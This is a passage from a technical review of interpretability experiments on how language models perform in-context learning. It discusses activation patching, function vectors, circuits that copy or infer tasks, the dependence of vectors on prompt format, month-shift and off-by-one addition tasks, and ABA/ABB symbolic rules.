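Most of the experiments described so far replaced a head's whole output or the residual stream at one position. Bakalova and colleagues instead patched the connection between two positions. In each attention head, position B has a query vector q, and every position A up to and including B has a key k and a value v. Leaving out scaling constants, the head's output at B is

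output at B = Σ_A w(A, B) v_A, where w(A, B) = exp(q_B · k_A) ÷ Σ_C exp(q_B · k_C)

The key affects how much attention A receives from B, and the value is the information that A contributes. To cut the connection from A to B, the researchers replaced A's key and value with those from a corrupted prompt, but only in the calculation for B. Other positions still received A's original key and value, and B's query vector was unchanged. The researchers patched every layer and head at once. After the patch, B can't get information specific to the clean prompt directly from A, although that information may still reach B through a third position.

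They then cut every connection outside a chosen set, using random words as the corruption, and have the model generate its answer. If accuracy is high, the remaining connections, which they call a circuit, are sufficient for the task.

In their first circuit, no example can influence another. Each input connects to its own output, and the outputs and the query all connect to the final separator, where the model predicts the answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter model with ten examples. The last column is for the circuit the researchers finally chose for each task, which for four of the tasks includes connections between examples.

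| Task | Full model | Separate examples | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 96 | 96 (same circuit) |
| Present-Past | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Person-Sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Capitalization | 99 | 55 | 97 |
| Country-Capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |

The separate-examples circuit keeps at least 85% of the full accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on Capitalization and Country-Capital. Adding connections between examples recovers most of the lost accuracy. The important connections for Capitalization run between outputs, while for Country-Capital the connections from each input to the next help more.

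How much these connections matter also depends on model size. In Gemma-2 9B and 27B, the separate-examples circuit reached 78% and 80% on Country-Capital, compared with about 90% for the full models. On Capitalization it reached 16% and 34%, even lower than in the small model.

Corrupting a prompt with random words removes everything except the template and the token counts, so it can't show what the extra connections carry. In the Country-Capital circuit with three examples, accuracy was 79%. When the researchers changed what the query position received from the earlier inputs, using random words lowered accuracy to 58%, but using other countries left it at 80%. So the earlier inputs give the later layers the information that the inputs are countries, and it makes no difference which countries they are. From the random-word result alone, one might have concluded that the model was retrieving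 particular examples.

### What reaches the final position

The connections from the example outputs to the final separator are especially relevant to the two accounts because most of the function-vector heads in each task take part in them. Bakalova and colleagues patched these connections with each kind of corrupted prompt.

Using arbitrary words as inputs or outputs largely destroyed performance. Using other valid pairs preserved it, even when the connections between examples carried information from a different valid prompt. The specific tokens therefore seem to have no effect on the answer through these connections. Using wrong pairs of the right types broke four of the five tasks, so in those tasks the outputs pass on something about the relation between input and output. The fifth task, Person-Sport, kept more than 90% of its full accuracy.

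These results favour the inference account for the four tasks, but they don't show how the heads choose which examples to use. A head might attend most to the examples whose inputs resemble the query, as an induction head that works by similarity would. To test this, the researchers replaced either the keys or the query vectors for these connections with those from another valid prompt. If attention depended on similarity to the query, the swap should misdirect the attention.

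Across all five tasks and both prompt lengths, accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points, and the largest change was an increase. The standard error of an 80% accuracy measured on 100 prompts is also 4 points. So the model doesn't seem to need similarity-based attention in these tasks.

In a footnote, Bakalova and colleagues mention a copying mechanism that the test might not rule out. An induction head that matched only the final tab would attend to the example outputs because they follow earlier tabs. Every valid prompt has its tabs in the same places, so neither swapping keys nor corrupting the prompt with random words would break this match. Such a head would have the attention pattern of induction even if its values carried information about the task instead of a token to copy. One could check this by taking the keys from valid examples written with colons while keeping the final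 separator a tab. If attention to the outputs collapsed, the head was probably matching separators.

The swap is also a weak test of attention when all the examples are equally informative, because the model can do just as well by attending to different ones. Wang and colleagues tried a similar swap on prompts that mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples, giving the ambiguous examples keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts. The function-vector heads lost most of their preference for the unambiguous examples, and attention depended largely on position. The reverse swap had a similar effect, so the keys in these prompts do carry information that guides attention.

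However, that information is mostly about the task rather than resemblance to the query. When Wang and colleagues changed the examples used to compute the final token's query vector, attention shifted towards ambiguous examples. Changing only the query word mainly reduced the total attention to examples. The capitalization task again differed, because the query word had more influence on which examples the heads attended to.

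Similarity-based copying does appear when the labels are arbitrary. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tests three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with words such as "foo" and "bar", so the right label can come only from the examples. The prompts in each pair differ in only one span. Replacing an example's sentence with one from the opposite class, while keeping its label, reduced the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 2.87. Patching only the keys at the label positions in the upper layers reproduced 2.35 of that reduction. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the advantage by only 0.08, so the effect came from the change of class.

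Gao and Gao conclude that induction heads match the query's class against the class stored at each label and copy the matching labels. Taking the keys from a valid prompt with the classes in a different order should sharply reduce accuracy on this task. Bakalova and colleagues' negative result thus applies to tasks where the model, once it has identified the task, can work out the answer from the query and what it learned in training.

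### Template cues and fallback copying

All four corruptions in the first table keep the template. If a corruption also removes the template, for example by replacing the examples with ordinary prose, heads that recognize the format can look like heads that infer the task in the patching results.

In an invented example, the correct answer has a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt, 0.30 when the template remains but the task is gone, and 0.05 when both are gone. Patching a head that carries only the information "this is a list of pairs" might raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.30, a normalized effect of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33%. The head would then look important for task inference, but its effect would be zero with a corrupted prompt that kept the template.

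Research on separators provides an example of this problem. Cho and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they zeroed attention to and from the separators inside examples, and suggested that the separators pass on information about the inputs. Bakalova and colleagues point out that the separators may have passed on only the information that a template was present. In their own experiments, the corrupted prompt had the same separators as the clean one. Cutting every connection that involved a separator other than the final one lowered the small model's score by at most 8 points with ten examples, and the 9-billion-parameter model's by at most 3. The two results needn't conflict, because Cho and colleagues used the word "label" as a separator, which could play a different role from a tab.

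Keeping the template creates another problem, because a list of random pairs still has an obvious repeated structure and the model has to produce something. When Bakalova and colleagues fully corrupted the connections from the example outputs to the final separator, the model often repeated the query or another word from the corrupted prompt. They suggest that the intact separators may explain this copying, since the final position can still detect the repeated structure.

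Heads that copy in the corrupted run might matter only once the task information is gone. Even if removing them changes the output of that run, a researcher can't conclude that the model solves the task by copying. To see whether the model depends on copying on the clean prompt, the researcher needs to noise the same heads there, with other valid pairs as the source.

Fallback copying can also distort the score of a denoising patch. If the score is the logit of "Berlin" minus the logit of the copied word, a patch that only suppresses copying will raise the score. As with Paris and Rome, the two logits need to be checked separately.

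Bakalova and colleagues sorted the model's errors into repetitions of the query, other words from the prompt, and words of the right output type. When wrong pairs preserved the output type, the model often answered a Country-Capital query with the wrong city. When the outputs were arbitrary words, it gave other kinds of answers, including words copied from the prompt. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the model often gives the right type of answer in the first case.

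### When wrong pairs still reveal the task

In Person-Sport, a prompt that pairs athletes with the wrong sports still has people as inputs and sports as outputs, which is apparently enough for the model to answer with the sport that the person in the query plays. The output type matters most. The model often still gave the right sport when the inputs were no longer people, but when the outputs were no longer sports, it copied words from the prompt or gave unrelated ones.

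This is a problem for experiments that use shuffled-label prompts, including the procedure Todd and colleagues used to find function-vector heads. They measure a head's causal indirect effect as the raw change in the correct answer's probability. Suppose this probability is 0.85 on clean prompts for two tasks, and shuffling lowers it to 0.10 for Country-Capital but only to 0.80 for Person-Sport. A head that closes 40% of the gap in both tasks scores 0.30 on the first and 0.02 on the second. The head may be just as important in Person-Sport, but the shuffled prompt already provides most of what it contributes.

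Dividing by the gap would give 40% for both tasks, but the result for Person-Sport would be unreliable. An error of 0.02 in the measured probability changes the normalized effect by 40 percentage points when the gap is 0.05, and by less than 3 points when the gap is 0.75. Adding a corruption that changes the output type would be better. The difference between the results of the two corruptions then shows how much of the model's performance comes from word types alone.

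The same issue underlies an older dispute about whether models learn anything from the labels in their prompts. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered performance by only 0–5 percentage points in nearly all models. They concluded that the models relied much less on the pairing of inputs with correct labels than people had assumed.

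Min and colleagues also changed other features of the prompt one at a time. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3–16 points in most of the set-ups they tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. When they removed the format of input–label pairs, performance was close to or worse than with no examples. These were changes to whole prompts, so they showed which features affected the answer but not where in the model they did so.

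The conclusion about labels was too broad to apply to in-context learning in general. Random labels in a two-label task are correct about half the time, so they remove most of the evidence for the right pairing without giving consistent evidence against it. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. Min and colleagues also reported that random labels lowered the same model's score by nearly 14 points on one financial dataset, and noted that synthetic tasks might depend more on correct labels.

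Bakalova and colleagues offer Person-Sport as an explanation for why wrong labels sometimes do little harm, proposing that the model infers the task from the word types and ignores the pairing. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest instead that attention may give less weight to uninformative examples, and that adding up the contributions of the rest may average out the noise. But averaging needs some correct examples, and GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from the examples on multiple-choice tasks even when every label was wrong. That result fits inference from word types better. The gain GPT-J lost on classification tasks suggests that it did use the pairing there.

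Renaming the labels is another way to separate the task from the words used to answer it. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) did this with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The source prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and the target prompt replaced them with "cat" and "dog", respectively. They paired prompts with different test sentences and opposite answers, such as a source whose answer is "true" and a target whose answer is "dog", and copied the residual stream at the last token from the source to the target. If the patch transfers the answer but not the word for it, the model should output "cat" on the target prompt.

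In Gemma-7B, patches in layers 1–17 mostly left the answer as "dog". Patches in layers 18–20 changed at least 70% of answers to "cat" with nearly all label sets. With patches in later layers, the model increasingly answered "true". Tao and colleagues infer that the model first works out the answer and then translates it into the prompt's labels. This order agrees with *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, which found that the correct label gained an advantage over the incorrect one after only a few layers, while the task's labels overtook unrelated words much later.

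But the patch may instead have produced the answer "cat" by moving a representation of the test sentences, which the target's later layers then classified. Tao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the two prompts had the same labels but different tasks, so only the source run had access to the task that gave the expected answer. In every setting but one, the rate of expected answers rose clearly above the 50% chance level before the layers where the first experiment stopped working. Tao and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence because the rates varied a lot between tasks and changing the task can change much else in the model. Still, the result makes it less likely that the patch carried only the test sentences.

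### Ambiguous examples

All the examples in a normal Present-Past prompt point to the same task. Bakalova and colleagues made a harder version with verbs such as "put" and "spread", whose present and past forms are identical. The example "put → put" fits both Present-Past and Copying, while "give → gave" fits only Present-Past.

The separate-examples circuit was 93% accurate on normal prompts but fell to 56% when seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, while the full model was still 95% accurate. So the circuit can convey the task when the examples agree but has trouble when they conflict.

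On the inference account, the ambiguous examples shouldn't outweigh the others. "Put → put" is about equally likely under both tasks, whereas "give → gave" is almost impossible under Copying, so three examples like "give → gave" should be enough to rule Copying out. The full model behaves roughly like this with ten examples, but it does less well with three. When two of the three were ambiguous, its accuracy was 66%, even though the third was enough to rule out Copying.

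Connections between examples again accounted for much of the difference. Adding the connections from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output raised accuracy from 56% to 68%. A larger set of connections that also included separators reached about 90%. The separators therefore contribute something here that they don't seem to in the standard tasks, so a finding that they carry only template information in one kind of prompt may not hold in another.

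These connections could help in two ways. The ambiguous examples might receive information from the others that the task is Present-Past, or the unambiguous examples might change in response to the ambiguous ones and override them. To test this, the researchers patched the connections from one group of outputs to the final separator, using prompts in which every example was ambiguous or every example was unambiguous. Accuracy before the patch was 90%.

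| Patched examples | Source prompt all ambiguous | Source prompt all unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 90% | 94% |
| Unambiguous | 2% | 46% |

Patching the ambiguous examples did not lower accuracy, which counts against the first explanation. In the patch that gave the 46% result, the unambiguous examples still showed the right task, but they came from a run that contained no ambiguous examples, and accuracy fell by about half. Mixing activations from two prompts can't easily explain this drop, since other valid pairs caused no such drop in the normal tasks. An unambiguous example seems to override the ambiguous ones only if its activations contain information about them.

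Most of the separate-examples circuit's errors on ambiguous prompts were copies. Bakalova and colleagues expected this because the ambiguous examples fit the Copying task, but the model also copies when it has no task. A different ambiguity would separate the two explanations. "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" fit both "give the capital" and "give the largest city", while "Canada → Ottawa" fits only the first. For the query "Australia", a model that inferred the capital task would answer "Canberra", one misled by the ambiguous examples would answer "Sydney", and one without a task would repeat "Australia" or another word from the prompt.

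## Clean prompts that carry more than the task: format and shift tasks

The corrupted prompt determines what information is missing from the target run, and a patch brings in whatever information it captures from the clean prompt. Averaging activations over many clean prompts cancels what varies between them, such as the query and its answer, but keeps what they share. If every prompt is a multiple-choice question, or uses only the months from September to December, the average can include information about that format or those months as well as the task.

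### One concept in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* measures how much function vectors depend on prompt format. It uses seven relations between words: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), effects (rain → wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appears in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English prompts. For antonyms, an open-ended prompt contains pairs such as "Q: goofy, A: serious", while one multiple-choice prompt lists four options for the opposite of "unveil" and gives the answer as "(d)", the letter for "conceal". The experiments used 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format, on two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion).

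They ranked the attention heads in two ways. The causal ranking follows Todd and colleagues' procedure, except that it averages each head's effect over all three formats. The other ranking uses representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, the researchers

1. recorded its output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts;
2. calculated the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts;
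3. marked each pair with 1 if both prompts showed the same concept, in whatever format, and with 0 otherwise;
4. calculated the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

A head scores highly if its outputs are more alike for prompts that share a concept. Two-thirds of the pairs marked 1 combine different formats, so a head whose outputs separate concepts only within a format can't score very high. The analysis doesn't intervene on the model's runs, so a high score shows what information a head's output contains but not whether the model uses it.

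The researchers built function vectors from the top causal heads and used the same method to build what they call concept vectors from the top similarity heads. The two kinds of vector come from different heads. In all four models, no head was in the top five of both rankings, and at most four were in the top 20 of both. The rankings overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 28 were in the top 100 of both, compared with about ten expected by chance.

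Function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Yet in Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had a mean similarity of 0.90, even across different concepts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though they also kept some information about format.

To see what the vectors do, the researchers added them to the residual stream at the last token of prompts that mixed two tasks. Each prompt had three examples of a concept, such as antonyms, then two examples of English-to-French translation and a query. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability from each antonym vector, in percentage points.

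| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French vector promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, apparently "sucré" and "doux". The multiple-choice vector promoted a piece of punctuation. If the researchers had recorded only the probability of "sweet", they might have thought the multiple-choice vector did nothing.

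The patching that selected the heads couldn't have revealed this problem, because the corrupted prompts had the same format as the clean ones. The target run therefore already contained any information about format that the patch carried. A well-matched corrupted prompt can help find heads that matter for a task, but it doesn't ensure that a vector built from those heads contains only the task.

The effect of language was similar. In the larger models, function vectors from French prompts raised the probability of French translations, and vectors from Spanish prompts raised it almost as much, although the test prompts contained no Spanish. The function vectors seem to carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language. In contrast, when the researchers added concept vectors from English prompts to prompts with Spanish antonyms, the vectors promoted the Spanish antonym, so the target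 prompt determined the language.

### Is there a shared task inside the vectors?

The researchers conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple choice". Multiple-choice prompts call for letters and open-ended prompts call for words, but this difference doesn't fully explain the low similarity, because the function vectors still grouped by format when the researchers changed the multiple-choice answers to words. Extra heads used in multiple choice don't fully explain it either, because the three heads in the top ten for every format also gave nearly orthogonal outputs for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

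Neither check rules out a small component that the formats share. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a concept part, v = f + c. The format part accounts for 90% of the vector's squared length and the concept part for 10%. If different formats, different concepts, and the two kinds of part are all orthogonal to each other, then

cosine for different concepts in one format = 0.90

cosine for one concept in different formats = 0.10

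These invented proportions give roughly the pattern the researchers found, even though the concept part is identical in every format. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a large format part can hide a small common part. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the concepts would show whether a common part exists.

Patching across formats provides some evidence for a shared part. The researchers took each head's average output from clean prompts in one format and patched it into corrupted prompts in another. They tried all six combinations in Llama 3.1 70B:

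| Patched from | Patched into | Largest average effect | Function-vector heads in the new top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

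None of the top five concept-vector heads appeared in any of these lists, so the separation between the two kinds of head isn't just a result of patching within a single format. Function-vector heads can also carry something useful from one format to another. Patching one head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the correct answer's probability by 0.23, which is hard to explain if the output contained only the layout.

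This makes the opening bracket weaker evidence against the idea that function vectors contain a task. The steering experiment combined five heads and multiplied their output by ten, which amplifies any format information along with the concept. A vector may contain enough of the task to help when a head is patched at its normal strength, but mostly produce punctuation when amplified.

Cross-format patching does not make function vectors independent of format. Patches into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The largest effect was 0.02, so it means little that a few familiar heads ranked highest. The results also don't show that concept-vector heads do nothing, because patching one head at a time can miss heads that work together or serve as backups. The researchers leave open whether these heads detect a task that the function-vector heads then carry out, or form a separate backup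 circuit. Concept vectors had little effect on prompts with only a query, but they could strengthen a concept that the prompt already demonstrated.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives another reason for caution about cosine similarity. Nadaf tested how well vectors transferred between eight wordings of each of 12 tasks, in six models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, switching to a different wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points for antonyms, plurals and past tenses. The largest drop was about 18 points, for English-to-Spanish translation. Once Nadaf took the task into account, the cosine similarity of two vectors explained at most 1.1% more of the variation in how well they transferred.

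These vectors are less likely to carry format. Each is the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts with the same wording but no examples, which removes much of the wording's contribution. The test is also easier because every prompt, including the target, names the task, as in "The opposite of X is" or "antonym(X) =". Nadaf's results show that dissimilar vectors can have similar effects, but not that a vector could carry an unnamed task from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

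Written instructions can differ from examples just as one format differs from another. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors from instructions with those from examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* cites their finding that different prompting methods led to different causal representations of a task.

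A vector tied to a format is consistent with the inference account, because Xie and colleagues' latent concepts can include a format, as in "antonyms in multiple choice". But a researcher who claims that the model represents "antonym" more abstractly needs to show that the same representation works in a format absent from the clean prompts.

### The wrong month

A vector that performs the wrong task in the right format is harder to notice than an opening bracket in a list of words. *The Imposters Among Us: Function Vectors That Ace Every Check*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes such a vector in Llama-3.2-3B.

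The task is to move a month forward by k months. With k = 3, the examples might be "March → June, April → July", and the answer for November is February. The researchers built function vectors for 12 different shifts, using Todd and colleagues' method. They did this for each of six sets of months: all 12, a set of nine, two runs of six consecutive months, and two runs of four. The number of examples in each prompt stayed the same, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated months more often.

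The vectors passed three common checks. The model could do the task from the examples. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98. Adding the vectors to prompts without examples also improved accuracy, which rose from 0.08 to 0.26 even for the worst set. But when the researchers read the individual outputs, they found that many of the vectors made the model give a month next to the one in the query, regardless of k.

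They measured this with a margin:

margin = share of outputs that are the correct month − share that are a neighbour of the query month

If the query is March and k = 5, August is correct, while February and April count as neighbours. A margin of +1 means the vector always produces the intended shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour. The researchers left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the correct answer is the query month itself or one of its neighbours.

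| Months in the clean prompts | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the worst shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The failure did not show in the average accuracy of 0.26 because that average included the three shifts that the margin leaves out. In the September–December set, 95% of outputs were neighbours. With a margin of −0.94, this implies that only about 1% were correct on the other nine shifts. Being right on three of the 12 shifts and wrong on the rest gives an accuracy of 0.25, close to the reported average.

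The other two checks couldn't have caught the error. Few-shot accuracy tests the model, not the vector, and it was higher with the restricted sets. Agreement between separate halves shows only that the procedure consistently produces the same vector, and it was also slightly higher with the restricted sets (similarities of 0.991–0.993, compared with 0.980 for the full set).

Simple copying doesn't explain the result. If a vector had stored the pairs from its examples, it should work best on the months in those examples. But the September–December vectors had a margin of −1.00 on those four months, so every output was a neighbour.

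The researchers attribute this to the low number of distinct months in each prompt. They suggest that a few repeated examples may not be enough to distinguish the task from the more familiar ones of giving the next or previous item. But these examples aren't ambiguous in the way that "put → put" is, because a single pair such as "March → June" rules out both the next and the previous month. The model also inferred the shift from the restricted prompts, and remained accurate even on months that were not in the examples. So the rule was present somewhere in the model, but the extracted vector didn't capture it.

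One possible reason is that the vectors for different shifts were already very similar. A common component made up 80–95% of them, and the number of months was only a small correction. If restricted prompts weaken or distort that correction, the vectors might encode little more than "give another month", and the model could default to a neighbouring month.

The sets also differ in more than diversity. All four that failed consist of consecutive months, while the two that worked do not restrict the prompts to a short run. Building vectors from January, April, July and October would separate the two explanations. If these vectors worked, the problem would be the consecutive months, and if they failed, it would more likely be the lack of variety.

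The evidence is limited to a forum post about one model and one family of tasks. It also covers only one way of extracting vectors, because vectors made with Hendel and colleagues' method had a negative margin even with all 12 months. But the failure seems stable, because none of the 672 combinations of layer and injection strength that the researchers tried gave the broken vectors a positive margin.

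### Scoring the intended task against a rival

The margin can be used well beyond months. For any task with a plausible rival,

margin = share of outputs that fit the intended task − share that fit the rival task

counted only on queries where the two tasks give different answers. It costs little to calculate, since the experimenter already has the outputs. For the multiple-choice antonym vector, the rival output would be the opening bracket.

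A margin, like a logit difference, is best reported with the two values it is calculated from, because a margin of +0.35 could come from shares of 35% and 0% or of 60% and 25%.

The experimenter also has to think of the right rival. In the month study, the researchers thought of the margin only after looking at the outputs. They also recommend reporting the number of distinct inputs in the examples, which would have revealed the problem before they injected any vectors.

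Real vectors with shuffled k labels are a better control here than random data for setting the threshold for a real effect, because they keep the large common component and break only the link to k. When the researchers compared the two, the threshold from random data was about 150 times too low in two tests and 100 times too high in another, relative to the threshold from shuffled labels.

### An extra step in addition

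One way to keep shared information out of the result is to put it in both prompts. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* does this with addition. The ordinary prompt is "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", with the answer 6, and the off-by-one prompt is "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", with the answer 7. The off-by-one prompt is the clean prompt because adding one is the behaviour under study, and the ordinary prompt is the corrupted one. The researchers used noising and looked for patches that changed the answer from 7 to 6.

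The two prompts have the same query, layout and numbers to add, so patching between them finds the components that handle the extra step, not those that read the format or add 3 and 3. The ordinary prompt also demonstrates a complete task, so the model has a definite answer to give when patching breaks the behaviour. If the corrupted prompt had used random words instead, the model might have fallen back on copying.

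The researchers used path patching, which lets a patched activation affect only a chosen later component, to trace the extra step through Gemma-2 9B. They propose that it works as follows:

1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model has already worked out that the answer should be 2.
2. The next token is 3. Previous-token heads at that position attend back to the equals sign and register the discrepancy.
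3. At the last equals sign in the prompt, function-induction heads attend to the answers in the examples, pick up the discrepancy and write "+1" into the residual stream.
4. In the last two layers, a further group of heads helps to settle the final answer, though their exact role is unclear.

Steps 2 and 3 have the structure of an induction circuit. As described earlier, ablating the function-induction heads turned every answer into an ordinary sum. The replacement outputs came from ordinary prompts, where these heads promote the ordinary sum, so the ablation could have promoted 6 as well as removing the "+1". But setting the heads' outputs to zero had the same effect, so removing their contribution was enough.

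To find out what the heads contribute, the researchers added the heads' outputs while the model processed prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the expected answer is 3. They tried each digit x from 0 to 9. One head promoted x + 1, another suppressed x − 1, another suppressed x, and another promoted all digits greater than x. Nine heads together made x + 1 more likely. If the heads had copied an answer from the examples, they would have promoted the same digit whatever the value of x.

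In their accuracy tests, the researchers also ensured that the correct answer never appeared as an answer in the examples. All six models could still do the task to some extent. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B did better when the correct answer was allowed to appear, which suggests that literal copying helps these models too.

### Copying an operation

An ordinary induction head retrieves a token, while a function-induction head retrieves a change to apply to a new number. The function-induction head fits the copying account in that it looks up information at particular places in the examples. But that information is an operation, which fits the inference account, and the model can use it to produce an answer that is nowhere in the prompt.

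Further patching of the same pair won't settle which label is right, because the disagreement is partly about what counts as copying. How a head finds information is separate from what that information contains, and here the head appears to search by induction but retrieve a rule.

The circuit also doesn't show that the model compares possible rules, as it would in Xie and colleagues' account. The model might just add up the discrepancies from the examples. A prompt in which half the sums are one too high and half are three too high could help distinguish these possibilities. A model that averages the discrepancies would tend to add two, while a model that selects one of the two demonstrated rules would add one or three.

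A small experiment in the same paper shows that high accuracy on a single task can wrongly suggest that a model infers the task from its examples. The researchers trained a three-layer transformer on an equal mixture of ordinary addition and off-by-two addition. It was 75.7% accurate on off-by-one prompts, which it had never seen, but only 16.0% accurate on ordinary addition and 10.6% on off-by-two addition. It had apparently learned to give the average of the two training tasks' answers, whatever the examples showed.

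The evidence for the circuit in Gemma-2 is stronger but incomplete. The researchers found the heads using four-example prompts, on which the model was only 33% accurate. The circuit accounts for about 78% of the logit difference between the ordinary and off-by-one runs.

They also compared function-induction heads with function-vector heads in Llama 2 7B and found no overlap. The function-induction heads are in the last three layers, and the function-vector heads are much earlier. But this model got only 6% of off-by-one sums right, and the combined effect of its function-induction heads was closer to adding two than adding one, so the lack of overlap is less informative than it would be in a model that could do the task well. The researchers suggest that function-induction heads may be a type of function-vector head that acts only when a task needs a late second step.

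The same heads in Gemma-2 9B also contribute to other tasks that involve a shift, such as replacing a letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. One of these tasks is addition in base 8, where digits run from 0 to 7. The correct answer is sometimes the same as in ordinary addition, as with 60 + 16 = 76. In other cases, one or both digits must change, so 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, and 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48.

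With 32 examples of base-8 addition, the model was right 93% of the time when base 8 and base 10 gave the same answer, 14% when only the last digit had to change, and 16% when both digits had to change. In these last two cases, it mostly gave the base-10 sum. Average accuracy on a test with equal numbers of the three kinds of problem would be 41%, even though the model had hardly learned when base 8 requires a different answer.

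## Prompts of different length: abstract ABA and ABB rules

When two prompts have the same number of tokens, an experimenter can patch each activation into the position with the same index. If one prompt has ten examples and the other has one, the index of the query in the shorter prompt can fall in the middle of an example in the longer one. Patching by index may then move the wrong information, and the result can be mistaken for evidence for or against copying by the model.

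The problem is easy to see in a task with a very regular layout. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models examples made of three randomly chosen tokens, with one repeated. Under the ABA rule the third item repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. With simple words in place of the random tokens, an ABA prompt might be "lamp ^ river ^ lamp, cloud ^ stone ^ cloud, fork ^ glass ^", with line breaks instead of commas. The answer is "fork", but it would be "glass" if the examples had followed ABB. Llama-3.1 70B answers correctly 95% of the time after two examples.

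A literal induction head can't produce "fork" because, at the final caret, it would promote the tokens that followed earlier carets: "river", "lamp", "stone", "cloud" and "glass". The only earlier "fork" comes before a caret.

The ABB rule gives weaker protection. The most recent caret came just before "glass", so a head that favoured the latest match would get ABB right without using any rule. The same head would incorrectly output "glass" under ABA, so it can't explain why a model does well on both. But it might be one reason weaker models do better on ABB. After one example, Gemma 2-2B is right on 57% of ABB prompts but only 17% of ABA prompts.

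Under either rule the answer is a word from the query, so the model has to copy something. What needs explaining is how it picks the word. Yang and colleagues propose a circuit with three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads act at the third item of each example. They attend to the earlier item that matches it and pass on that item's place in the example, not its identity. The third item thereby gets a label, A or B, that is the same whatever the tokens are.
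2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads act at the final separator. They attend to the last item of each example and predict the next label.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads attend from the final separator to the query item with that label and copy its token.

Under this proposal, the model infers which variable comes next and then copies the token that goes with it. Yang and colleagues found that heads' symbolic induction scores correlated at only 0.13 with their ordinary induction scores, but at 0.82 with their function-vector scores. Some of the 0.82 correlation is expected, since both scores measure the effect of patching a head at the final position on the same ABA and ABB tasks.

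### Changing the rule or changing the answer

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues used two pairs of prompts. Both have the same target, where the subscripts number the examples and N is the query:

target: A₁ B₁ A₁ … A_N B_N

source with a different rule: B₁ A₁ A₁ … B_N A_N

source with a different answer: A₁ B₁ A₁ … B_N A_N

The first source swaps the first two items everywhere, which turns ABA into ABB but leaves the correct answer as A_N. The second source keeps the rule and swaps only the items in the query, so the correct answer becomes B_N. In the example, the target ends in "fork ^ glass ^", and both sources end in "glass ^ fork ^".

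| Source | Source's own answer | If the patch moves the literal answer | If the patch moves the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rule (ABB) | fork | fork | glass |
| Different answer (still ABA) | glass | glass | fork |

The target's own answer is "fork", so in each pair only one kind of transfer changes the output. With the first source, "glass" is the wrong answer in both unpatched runs and becomes the expected answer only if the later layers apply the source's rule to the target's query, as with "dry" in the three-outcome test. With the second source, an output of "glass" means that the patch moved a token.

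Yang and colleagues score a patch by how much it changes the logit difference between "glass" and "fork". If a patch raises the logit for "glass" from 8 to 11 and leaves the logit for "fork" at 12, the score is 3, although the model still answers "fork".

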